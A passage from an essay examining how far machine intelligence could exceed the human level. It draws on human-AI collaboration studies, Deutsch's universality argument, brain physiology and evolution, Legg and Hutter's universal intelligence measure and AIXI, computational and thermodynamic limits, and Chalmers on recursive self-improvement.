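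In the last three studies, doctors and AI together beat either one alone, and in all three the doctors on their own were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and doctors did more harm than good when they overruled it. (The formula is only approximate here, because doctors sometimes abandoned a diagnosis that the AI shared.) Seven studies are too few to establish a rule, but Vaccaro and colleagues also report that dividing the work between human and AI was associated with better results. They warn that this finding is exploratory and doesn't show cause and effect.

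The more accurate an AI is, the harder it is for a person to improve its answers by overruling it. If an AI is right 80% of the time, the odds that it is wrong on a given case are 1 to 4, so a doctor should overrule it only on a sign that is more than four times as common when the AI is wrong as when it is right. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the sign has to be more than 99 times as common. Some knowledge passes even that test. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of someone who uses a formula to predict whether a man will go to the cinema, and who knows that the man has just broken his leg. But the person's advantage in such a case disappears once somebody gives the machine the same information.

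Knowing how confident each side is doesn't solve the problem. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers yes-or-no questions on which both sides are calibrated, meaning that when either gives a 70% chance, the event happens 70% of the time. Even then, any rule for combining their predictions that guarantees a result no worse than the less accurate side's must always defer to the same side, except possibly when the other is completely certain. To do better, people have to learn how the machine's mistakes relate to their own.

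Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that these experiments mostly test single tasks. A person who defers to a machine on every diagnosis may still decide which patients to test and what to do with the results. Narayanan and Kapoor expect human work to shift towards specifying what people want and supervising the systems that carry it out. That work would be a real contribution for as long as machines are worse at it than people.

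An experiment could also test this by giving an AI a whole project to run alone, giving a skilled team the same project and the same AI, and repeating the comparison with each new generation of systems. If the team kept a clear lead, the case for counting people together with their tools would be strong. If the lead shrank to nothing, as happened in chess, people would do best by deferring to the AI, and "people with AI" would no longer differ in practice from the AI alone. The answer will probably differ from field to field, but one field in which machines did better alone could be enough to matter.

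### Co-superintelligence

Narayanan's keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), ended with a vision of "co-superintelligence", which humans and AI would reach together. Weston and Foerster had already used the word in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), where they argue that human researchers and AI systems should work together on AI research so that both become more capable. They think this is safer and easier to achieve than self-improving AI.

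In the keynote, Narayanan advises people to build skills that complement AI, including taste and judgement. Someone who expects AI to replace all human work might instead try to get rich before their skills become worthless, and Narayanan thinks that person could waste the best time in history to learn.

In the keynote, Narayanan defends the view of AI as a normal technology "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Ten months earlier, he and Kapoor had said that their core thesis would hold even if AI improved itself. Narayanan still doubts that any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. But a sceptic who relies on the keynote has to argue that no break with the past will come, a claim that can't be supported by the argument about tools.

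How companies design the machines also affects whether people remain useful partners. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, ask us to imagine a world without open-source software, in which companies trained coding agents to produce finished programs in machine code. Programmers could hardly read the results, let alone improve them, so the agents would replace programmers instead of amplifying their abilities. They want "white box agents", which show their sources, assumptions and uncertainties so that a person can step in halfway through. They also want systems quick enough to hold a real conversation while working. They write that true collaboration raises very different technical problems from the ones developers of today's agents work on.

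If so, co-superintelligence is a goal that competition could keep people from reaching, and it isn't evidence that AI will never outgrow its human partners. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if a person has to approve every action an AI takes, most of the benefit of automation disappears. The person then either approves everything without checking or loses out to a rival with a less safe system. Narayanan and Kapoor hope that looser forms of supervision can avoid both outcomes. That is plausible for an ordinary business, where mistakes are expensive and firms have time to learn from them, but less clear for two opposing armies.

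### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch (2019) argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that there is a limit to how different two minds can be. Computers are universal, meaning that one with a small set of basic operations and enough memory can imitate any other. This is why a laptop can run a program written for a quite different machine. Deutsch holds that all thinking is computation. A person with a pencil and plenty of paper can carry out the basic operations, so human brains "can think anything that AGIs can", given enough time and memory. (For Deutsch, an AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that creates explanations as people do.) He adds that technology can equalise both speed and memory, and concludes that we would be mistaken to fear that AGIs will see us as we see insects.

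The Deep Dish's *Book Review The Beginning of Infinity*, which covers Deutsch's best-known book, explains that unlike other universal computers, people can create explanations. A Game Boy can run other programs, but it doesn't explain anything. Deutsch thinks a mind either has the ability to create explanations or lacks it. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he argues that every thinking being must gain knowledge by guessing and then criticising the guesses, so an AGI has no higher method to discover. In Nautilus' *Are We Important to the Universe*, he contrasts explanation with the knowledge that evolution stores in genes, which covers only things that affected whether a gene survived. People were able to learn about quasars, for example, which evolution could never have done.

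A common reply is that an ant's brain may be a universal computer too, and nobody expects an ant to learn physics. Deutsch's defenders answer that people can learn to follow any set of instructions and ants can't, so universality belongs to the way humans learn. The distinction is reasonable, but it weakens the argument, because the argument then rests on a conjecture about how one species learns rather than on a proven theorem about computers.

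People also differ in what they manage to grasp. Given eternal youth and a laptop, some people might eventually work out quantum mechanics while others never would. If so, either there is a sharp line between the two groups, which no one has found, or the ability comes in degrees, and some other mind might have more of it than the best human. Deutsch could reply that the people who fail lack interest or education rather than ability, and no one can run the experiment to check.

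Following the steps of a calculation is also different from understanding it. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of the Ackermann function, which takes two numbers and grows so fast that even A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits. Someone with unlimited paper and time could compute A(5, 5) by following simple rules, without any sense of what the answer means. Likewise, a child in kindergarten could learn to manipulate the symbols of group theory without knowing what they have to do with semiconductors. Deutsch cites Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was, but Einstein could take the important results back into his own head and keep reasoning with them. When a result is too large for that, if anything understands it, it is the person and the paper together as one system.

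The discussion also raises the problem that people couldn't notice a thought that no human can think, because noticing it would mean thinking it. So we would know of no such thoughts whether or not Deutsch was right. Machines might provide indirect evidence. Deutsch's claim would look much weaker if an AI kept producing designs that worked, and good scientists with every available tool still couldn't explain why after decades of study.

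The forum debate hasn't settled whether humans are universal in Deutsch's sense, but the question of human destiny may not depend on the answer, because a mind's power depends on what it has understood so far rather than on what it could eventually understand. Deutsch argues that early humans had brains fully capable of creative thought, but that for hundreds of thousands of years their cultures suppressed new ideas so thoroughly that almost nobody invented anything. If he is right, a species capable of explaining everything can still live that long with crude tools and terrible diseases.

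### A thousand years in one

A mind that thought like a good human scientist but a thousand times faster would have no thoughts that people couldn't have. But a problem that took it one year would take a person of equal skill a thousand years. If the two were rivals and each had a month to plan the next move, the machine could do about 83 years of human thinking in that month.

More people would help only if they could split up the problem. A thousand people could finish a thousand years of one person's work in one year if it divided perfectly. But if a tenth of the thinking has to happen in sequence, because each step depends on the one before, that part alone would take 100 years, however many people joined in.

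People with tools face the same difficulty. If computers did 99% of the work instantly and left 1% to human thought, the person would still need ten years. To keep up with the machine, people would have to hand over 99.9% of the thinking, and by then they would be close to deferring to it. Narayanan and Kapoor think of speed mainly as fast calculations and quick reactions, which few jobs require. The example is a slow problem that involves neither. A faster thinker gains most on slow problems, provided that thinking is what takes the time. If the work included an experiment that ran for a decade, both the person and the machine would have to wait for it.

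Deutsch would answer that the same technology will speed up human thought. It may eventually, but a faster chip speeds up an AI as soon as someone installs it, and brains have no comparable upgrade. A contest between humans and AI could be over before one arrived. Other differences in quantity could matter too. A person can hold a few ideas in mind at once and work on one hard problem at a time. A machine that held thousands of ideas and worked on a million problems in parallel would solve many of them before its human rivals finished their first, even if it never thought anything beyond human reach.

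Universality is more reassuring where there is no contest. If a machine found a cure that would have taken people a thousand years to find, they could still use it at once, and if Deutsch is right they could eventually learn why it worked. Following an explanation is often much quicker than finding one. In a contest such as a war, however, one side can lose before it understands the other's plan, even if it could understand the plan eventually.

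## What brains and evolution suggest about the human level

If Deutsch is right that people with fully modern minds used crude tools for hundreds of thousands of years, the date when civilisation began is little evidence about brains. A popular argument that intelligence can rise above the human level depends on the opposite view, that civilisation began almost as soon, in evolutionary time, as a species was clever enough to build one. If so, humans should be near the minimum intelligence that a civilisation requires, and there is no reason to expect them to be near the maximum.

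### The argument from timing

The best-known version is in the book *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He thinks we filled that niche because we got there first, not because we are especially well adapted to it. Similar ideas had appeared earlier on the forum LessWrong. In *Humans are not automatically strategic* (2010), Anna Salamon asked why people pursue their own goals so badly. For example, many people who type for hours a day never learn to use more than two fingers. Salamon's most basic explanation was that humans are "only just on the cusp of general intelligence".

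The blog Technically Exists (2018) argues that a species early in its civilisation has roughly the lowest level of intelligence needed to build one. Primate intelligence had been rising for about 5 million years when people took up farming, roughly 12,000 years ago. Since then people have built the whole of civilisation, while evolution has had time for only very minor changes. If a lower level of intelligence had been enough, a less intelligent ancestor would have built a civilisation first, and its members would now be the ones wondering about their level of intelligence.

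Twelve thousand years is a short time in the evolution of the human brain. According to *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014), our ancestors' brains were about the size of a chimpanzee's when they began to grow about 2.5 million years ago, and they have tripled since. A chimpanzee's brain weighs about 420 grams and a human's about 1,350. Steady growth would have added about 4.5 grams every 12,000 years.

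The argument tacitly assumes that brain power determined when civilisation began. Bostrom stated this assumption in a short 2009 essay, writing that human brain power is arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. If something else was holding civilisation back, people could have been clever enough to build cities long before they did.

Something other than intelligence probably determined when people first built cities. *How minimal is our intelligence?*, a 2012 LessWrong post, attributes the timing to climate and crops. A city needs food that lasts through famine years, which in practice means grain. The Fertile Crescent had an unusual variety of suitable grasses, but its climate became stable only when the last ice age ended about 12,000 years ago. Nobody built a city during an earlier warm period, between 130,000 and 110,000 years ago. The post suggests,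 more speculatively, that people then still depended on fish from African lakes and rivers for a fatty acid that growing brains need, so they couldn't settle where the right grasses grew. A stronger point is that isolated peoples in several parts of the world all took up farming within a few thousand years of one another. They are unlikely to have all become cleverer at once, but a change in climate would have affected all of them.

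This weakens the argument from timing less than it seems to. Suppose the climate delayed civilisation by 100,000 years. At the average pace, human brains would have grown by only 37 grams in that time, or less than 3%. Size is a crude measure, and changes in organisation could have mattered more. But unless people had been capable of civilisation for far longer than that, they would still be fairly close to the minimum it requires.

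A more serious problem is that we can't infer how far away the maximum is from the fact that we are near the minimum. If the argument is right, it would be a coincidence for the maximum to be just above us, because what a species needs in order to start farming and writing has no obvious connection with what physics allows a mind to do. Like Muehlhauser's point about the birth canal, though, the argument is much weaker when applied to single tasks.

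### What limits a brain

The physics of brains offers more direct evidence. A brain needs food, cooling and a great deal of wiring, and it must fit through the birth canal. The brain figures in this table are from Hofman and from Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011).

| Constraint | In a human brain | In a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | About 15 watts; the brain is 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the body's energy at rest | A large data centre draws millions of times as much |
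| Heat | Blood must carry 15 watts out of a space of about 1,500 cm³ | Still a limit, but engineers can add cooling |
| Birth | The head must fit through the mother's pelvis | No equivalent |
| Signal delay | At least 1 to 5 milliseconds across the cortex | Light crosses 300 metres in 1 microsecond |
| Noise | Axons, the fibres that carry signals, become uselessly noisy at a width of 150 to 200 nanometres | Very small transistors also misbehave, but engineers can change the design |
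| Wiring | Long-range connections fill about 35% of the brain | Still a limit, but the machine can fill a building |

The limit on size at birth is the only one that does not apply to machines at all. The others still apply, but a machine has far more space and power than a brain.

Hofman thinks the pelvis is unlikely to be what limits human brain growth, so birth may have mattered less than Muehlhauser supposed when he used it to explain why evolution stopped where it did. Hofman also thinks heat and energy alone wouldn't stop the brain from growing until it was at least ten times its present size. In his account, wiring and delay are the most important limits.

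If every one of U units in a brain sends a fibre to every other, the number of connections is

C = U(U − 1),

so 10 units need 90 connections and 20 units need 380. Doubling the units roughly quadruples the wiring. Real brains avoid this by connecting each unit to only a small share of the others, but the wiring still grows faster than the rest. It takes up 9% of the brain in a pygmy marmoset and 35% in a human, and Hofman's model predicts about half in a primate with a brain of 3,000 cm³.

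Signals also have further to travel in a larger brain. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but Scientific American reports that doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses and raises its speed by only about 40%. At that rate, doubling the speed takes about four times the energy. Thinner axons would let neurons pack more closely, but they are more prone to false signals. The molecular valves that produce a nerve impulse sometimes open by accident, and in a thin enough axon a single opening can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain probably misfire about six times a second. If they were slightly thinner, they would misfire more than 100 times a second.

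Hofman concludes that a brain built on the human plan would reach its maximum processing capacity at about 3,500 cm³, two to three times the present volume. Beyond that, the growing cortex would crowd out the parts beneath it. He also cites Cochrane and colleagues, who calculated in 1995 that the human brain is 20 to 30% below the optimum, which it would reach at about twice its current size. If so, the best possible brain of this type would process only about 25 to 43% more than ours. Several of the neuroscientists in the Scientific American article also expect diminishing returns. One of them, Gerhard Roth, notes that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have very different brains but use the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation. Since these lineages arrived at the same design separately, there may be little left to improve.

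This is the best biological evidence for a ceiling not far above the human level, but it applies only to brains made of neurons. Hofman writes that human evolution has nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence, and his model assumes that the brain's basic plan stays the same.

The history of brains shows how much depends on that assumption. In most mammals, neurons get larger as brains do, so the number of neurons rises more slowly than brain size. In primates, neurons hardly grow as brains get larger. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, but a rodent with as many neurons would need a brain of 45 kilograms. A biologist who had studied only rodents could have calculated a ceiling for intelligence that was correct for rodents but far below the human level. Evolution got past that limit with a modest change in one kind of cell. Replacing cells with chips is a much bigger change,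 and engineers can also start from scratch, which evolution can't.

### What the savannah didn't select for

Evolution could also have stopped at the human level for reasons that have little to do with how useful more intelligence would be. Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Wisdom of Nature*, argue that evolution balanced the benefits of a better brain against its drawbacks for hunter-gatherers, who were often short of food. A cleverer person whose brain burned more calories might have starved. Today many people would happily eat more to have more mental energy. Bostrom and Sandberg add that the demands on brains have also changed. Hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten, and nobody needed to read before writing existed.

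The AI Futures Project uses the same idea against Narayanan and Kapoor, who think people are already close to irreducible error in forecasting. It argues that life on the savannah didn't reward people for getting the best possible Brier score, a measure of how far a forecaster's probabilities were from what happened, so there is no particular reason to think that humans reached it. The group adds that if farming led to further selection for intelligence in the past 10,000 years, as some evidence suggests, evolution on the savannah can't have produced the highest level possible.

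In a footnote, however, the AI Futures Project concedes that people might have reached the limit of forecasting anyway, since nobody knows where it is. This concession matters because people can reach the limit of a task they didn't evolve to do. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, for example. People can also be very good at more complex tasks of this kind. A comment on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias points out that humans invented guns and space shuttles with brains that had never faced any direct pressure to invent either. The savannah argument therefore removes one reason to believe that people are at the ceiling, but it can't show how large the gap is on any task.

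The differences between people are more informative. As the AI Futures Project observes, the most skilled person in a village of 100 will usually lose to the most skilled in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. If a task left no room to improve, all three would tie. So when the best person from a larger group keeps winning, even people just below the top have room to improve. A reader of the essay replied that athletic records improve by smaller and smaller amounts, which suggests that the limit isn't far above the current champion. That may be true of runners, but the limit applies only to human legs, and the motorcycles Ceglowski mentions exceeded it long ago.

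### Brains or culture

Like Grace, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and others credit human dominance mostly to shared knowledge. Each generation learns most of what the last one knew and adds a little, so after enough generations a group has tools and skills that no single member could have invented. A LessWrong post, *How Smart Are Humans?*, suggests that language alone would probably have given humans a very large advantage, even if they were otherwise no more intelligent than other primates.

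Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same problems to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half, who were too young to have learned to read or gone to school. Some problems were physical and others were social, such as learning from a demonstration. *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007) reports that when food was placed inside a tube, the apes bit the tube and tried to break it, while the children copied the way the experimenter got in.

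According to the summary in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, the children did about as well as the chimpanzees on the physical problems and much better than either ape species on the social ones. If humans simply had better brains all round, the children should have been ahead on both. The paper interprets this to mean that young children's skill at physical problems is still about the same as that of the ancestor we shared with chimpanzees some 6 million years ago.

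The tie is weak evidence for that conclusion. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental development ahead of them and could go on to learn things, such as algebra, that no adult chimpanzee learns. The demonstrators were also human, which may have helped the children. And the tests may not be very sensitive. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that when 18 macaques and baboons took the same tests, their results were largely comparable to those of the apes. A rhesus macaque's brain weighs about 95 grams, less than a quarter as much as a chimpanzee's. If the tests barely register that difference, they could also miss a real difference between chimpanzees and children.

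Another experiment looked at how knowledge builds up within a group. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* describes how Dean and colleagues gave groups of preschool children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box that released better rewards for longer sequences of actions. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* reports that the more advanced solutions spread among the children but not among the chimpanzees or monkeys. The children often taught, imitated and shared with each other, and the researchers didn't see the other animals do so.

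So culture seems to depend on brains after all, though perhaps on a few particular abilities rather than general cleverness. However, *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* raises the possibility that knowledge accumulates simply because individuals pass behaviour on, without any special mental abilities.

Culture may also improve brains. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared two closely related species living in similar zoo conditions. The Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean ones. A likely explanation is that a clever animal gains more when it has others to learn from, so sociable species evolve better brains. Hanson makes a similar guess in Overcoming Bias' *Whence Better Brains?*. The Scientific American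 article persuaded him that brain hardware had mattered more in human history than he'd thought. He suggests that densely packed neurons let primates evolve bigger brains, which then supported bigger social groups. On this view, humans needed both brains and culture to become powerful.

AI systems learn from a large part of what people have written. The cultural account gives good reason to doubt that a brilliant machine would achieve much without such knowledge, but nobody is building a machine that has to start from nothing. Bostrom's 2009 essay points out that each copy of a machine mind could begin with everything its predecessors knew, whereas a human child has to start again. This supports Grace's guess that AI systems would outdo people at drawing on shared knowledge. The cultural account still gives the sceptic some support, because people found out much of what they know by trying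 things over many generations, and a machine can't copy knowledge that nobody has yet.

### One step, taken once

People who expect a superintelligence to be powerful often point to the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Our brains are about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and consist of the same kinds of cells, yet the survival of chimpanzees now depends on what humans decide. This shows that a moderate change in a brain can bring an enormous change in power.

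The evolution of humans from apes is much weaker evidence about the next step, because it happened only once and brain size, language and culture all changed together. If general brainpower was the main cause, a mind as far above us as we are above chimpanzees might be just as far ahead in power. But the decisive change may have been our ancestors' new ability to pass on knowledge faster than they lost it, a threshold that a species can cross only once. In that case a more intelligent mind would still have advantages over us, but the history of apes would give no reason to expect a second leap of the same size.

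The threshold may not be sharp. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes evidence from the primatologist Christophe Boesch that wild chimpanzees have built up some techniques, such as cracking nuts and extracting honey from underground nests, in stages. If so, chimpanzees accumulate a little knowledge, though far less than humans do, and a machine might accumulate it faster than humans. But nobody watched these techniques develop, so researchers have to infer their history from differences between groups.

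Machines allow a cleaner comparison than evolution did. Researchers can train two AI systems on the same text, so that both have the same language and inherited knowledge, and make one much larger. Any difference in what they can do then comes from size, not culture. If the larger system kept making discoveries that the smaller one couldn't make however long it worked, it would be hard to argue that only the first step mattered.

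## How high the maximum could be: formal definitions, computation and physics

The limits that wiring and heat place on brains might not apply to other kinds of reasoner. To ask how well any reasoner could do, we need a definition of good performance that doesn't mention brains. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed that definition as a formula.

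### A score for every possible agent

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. The agent can be a program, a person at a keyboard or anything else that picks actions. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent player should eventually notice and change the guess.

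An agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and that never pays out more than 1 in total reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed general-purpose computer, called the reference machine.

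Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 but continues with 58, and an agent that expected 58 would usually do badly.

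The weights add up to no more than 1, and no environment gives a total reward above 1, so no agent can score above 1. The actual maximum is lower, because some environments give little reward whatever the agent does. Hutter had already described the agent that reaches this maximum, which he called AIXI. On each turn, AIXI considers every environment that fits what has happened so far, weights each by its simplicity, works through all possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

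AIXI doesn't always get the best outcome. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Anyone who says yes gets the note, so a sensible player soon says yes every time. But the questioner plans to shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. A player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and live. AIXI would presumably say yes, because that is the better bet on the evidence. Its score is therefore the best an agent can expect when it doesn't know which environment it is in.

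Legg and Hutter don't know what a human would score. They suggest that people might not do much better than some machine learning programs, because so much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that the measure is a theoretical definition and isn't suitable for testing real agents directly. The measure therefore shows that a maximum exists, but not how far below it people are.

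### The choice of reference machine

The distance also depends on the reference machine. Switching machines changes the complexity of every environment by at most a fixed number of bits, but an environment's weight depends exponentially on its complexity, so a difference of 100 bits can change the weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter thought the choice of machine mattered little because the difference in bits is bounded.

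In a toy case with three environments, A, B and C have complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits on the first machine, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The second machine swaps the complexities of A and C, so A's weight falls to 1/8 and C's rises to 1/2.

| Agent | Reward in A, B and C | Score, first machine | Score, second machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.325 |
| Specialist in C | 0, 0, 1 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

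The generalist wins on the first machine and the specialist on the second, although neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the full measure has the same problem in an extreme form. They choose a reference machine that gives most of the weight to a world that seems ordinary while the agent follows one fixed rule of behaviour, but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. An agent that follows the rule can then score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and this works for almost any rule that a computer could follow. With another choice of machine, the original AIXI scores close to the minimum.

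These machines are contrived, and nobody would choose one to compare a person with a mouse. But Leike and Hutter also point out that nobody has found a natural reference machine, so there is no agreed figure for the gap in intelligence between people and AIXI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that any single number for intelligence is arbitrary therefore applies even to the most careful definition available.

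### What no machine can compute

No machine can implement AIXI. To find the complexity of an environment, a program would have to rule out every shorter description, which in general requires knowing which programs will ever finish running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that there are limits even to approximating AIXI. Under AIXI's default definition, no program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on its choices. One obstacle is that two actions may be equally good, and a program may never be able to establish that they tie. An agent that accepts a slightly lower expected reward avoids this difficulty, and if reward over an endless future is suitably defined, a program's guesses can eventually settle on that agent's choices. Anyone can stop the program and take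 its current answer, which will be close to correct if the program has run for long enough, but nobody can know how long that is.

If the agent has a fixed number of turns, a finite table could list the best action for every situation. But with ten possible observations per turn, a table for 100 turns would need about 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. AIXI's score is therefore more like a perfect score on a test than the highest score physics allows. Legg and Hutter deliberately ignored how much computation an agent needs, writing that they don't care whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. For a real machine, the amount of computation a problem requires determines whether the machine can solve it at all.

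### Hard problems and good enough answers

Computational complexity theory studies how fast the work grows as a problem gets bigger. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer that is a million times faster can handle only 20 more items in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million. For some problems, such as perfect play in chess generalised to boards of any size, mathematicians have proved that the work must grow roughly this fast, however intelligent the reasoner.

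Planning becomes harder when the planner can't see everything. Leike and Hutter's paper on computability lists the known results for standard models of planning. When the planner can see the full state of the world, the work grows at a manageable rate. When part of the state is hidden, even deciding whether a good enough plan exists is a problem that most computer scientists expect has no fast general solution. In the most general version, with no limit on how far ahead the plan runs, no program can always find the best plan. Diplomacy and war involve hidden information, so a superintelligence couldn't count on finding perfect plans.

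A proof that a problem is hard limits people as well as machines, but it isn't evidence that people are close to that limit. Such proofs also usually concern worst cases and exact answers, and good answers to ordinary cases may be easy to find. For example, finding the shortest route through a thousand towns by trying every order would take far too long. But if going directly between two towns is never longer than going through a third, a method from 1976 guarantees a route at most 50% longer than the shortest, and the best programs usually come within a few per cent.

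This supports the sceptics on some tasks and their opponents on others. If a delivery firm's routes are already within 2% of the shortest, a superintelligence could shorten them by at most 2%. In chess, however, a player can win by playing better than the opponent, even if imperfectly. Some tasks don't allow partial success. For example, an encryption key with one wrong digit won't decrypt a message.

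### Landauer's limit

Physics also limits how much computing a machine can do with a given amount of energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693. At a room temperature of 300 kelvins, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A device running on 20 watts, slightly more than a human brain uses, could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

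In the Forethought research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) put the learning of a human lifetime at 10²⁴ operations. Spread over 30 years, or about a billion seconds, that is 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain. If a simple arithmetical operation erases about ten bits, as they guess, a 20-watt machine at Landauer's limit could do about 7 × 10²⁰ operations a second, or 700,000 times as many as the brain. Estimates of the brain's computation are very uncertain, but even if this one is a thousand times too low, the machine would still be 700 times as fast.

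According to the same note, present chips do about 10¹³ operations per joule. On 20 watts, they would do 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a fifth of the estimate for the brain. Evolution has therefore produced an efficient computer, but it is far from the physical limit. That limit may not be final, because it applies only to operations that erase information, and a "reversible" computer would avoid most erasures.

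More operations don't always give better results. The best forecast for the weighted coin is still right 70% of the time, however many calculations go into it. If the work on a problem doubles with each extra item, 700,000 times as many operations allow for 19 more items. Trying every possible 256-bit encryption key, with one bit erased per key, would take the Sun's whole output for about 3 × 10²² years. A more intelligent attacker would look for a flaw in the cipher instead. Whether one exists is a mathematical question and doesn't depend on the energy supply.

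### How far AI could go

Davidson and colleagues used such physical limits to estimate how far AI could improve, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. They measured progress in "effective compute", in which halving the computation a program needs for the same result counts as much as doubling the hardware.

| Source of improvement | Estimated room | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 10¹³ times | People learn from far less computation than AI, and human learning is itself inefficient |
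| Better chips | 10⁶ times | The gap between present chips and Landauer's limit |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | 10⁵ times | AI could use a larger share of electricity, and solar power could supply much more |
| More chips, with all the Sun's energy | a further 10⁹ times | Solar collectors in space |

Multiplied, these factors give 10²⁴ without space-based power and 10³³ with it. The chip figures rest on physics, but the software figure, which matters most in the near term, rests largely on judgement. Davidson and colleagues start with a future AI system that they expect to need 10²⁹ operations of training. This is 10⁵ times the figure for a human lifetime, so they infer that software could improve at least that much. They then multiply by a further 10⁴ to 10¹² because human learning falls short of the best possible. For instance, people spend little of their lives in focused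 study, and evolution found the brain's algorithms by blind search. The midpoint of the total range is 10¹³. They describe the work as a rough research note.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), another Forethought publication, estimates that effective compute grew about ten-million-fold between OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and GPT-4, released in 2023. GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences that mostly made no sense, and GPT-4 could answer sophisticated questions about science and law. A factor of 10¹³ would amount to almost two more jumps of that size from software alone. Nobody has shown that the next jump would change as much as the last, but a sceptic who thinks that AI must soon reach physical limits would have to explain why these estimates are wrong by many powers of ten.

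### Chalmers on the space of possible minds

Intelligence could exceed the human level, but that doesn't mean anyone can build an AI that does. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers examines the usual argument that AI will get beyond that level by recursive self-improvement, which Chollet thinks can't lead to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers defines superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

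Chalmers lists three structural reasons the process could fail. Humans might be at or near the upper limit of possible intelligence. Greater intelligence might be possible, but humans might not be able to build it. Or each improvement might lead to a smaller one.

Chalmers thinks the laws of physics probably limit intelligence, but he sees little reason to place the limit near the human level, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach it. He also expects people to be able to copy physical systems such as brains and then improve the copies. They might get stuck at a design that no small change can improve, but they can also switch to a quite different design.

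Chalmers takes diminishing returns most seriously. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence rises a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gain starts at 10% and halves with each generation, the total gain never passes about 21%. The argument therefore needs what he calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He defends it by suggesting that a fairly small gap in ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

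That is one example, from a time when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. Chalmers gives a better reason to hesitate in *The Singularity: A Reply*, where he repeats a parody he heard from a teacher in one of his audiences. If we could train a "superteacher" better than any existing teacher, it could train a still better one, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects this, probably because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because pupils' brains have limits. Designing AI may differ on both points, but we need evidence that it does.

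In the same reply, Chalmers admits that he has no knockdown argument that superintelligence is possible. He adds that speed and numbers might almost suffice without it. A system that could do in one second what hundreds of brilliant people did in five years on the Manhattan Project would be far beyond us, even if it had no better ideas than they did. (Mukunda would reply that such a system would still have to wait for the uranium.)

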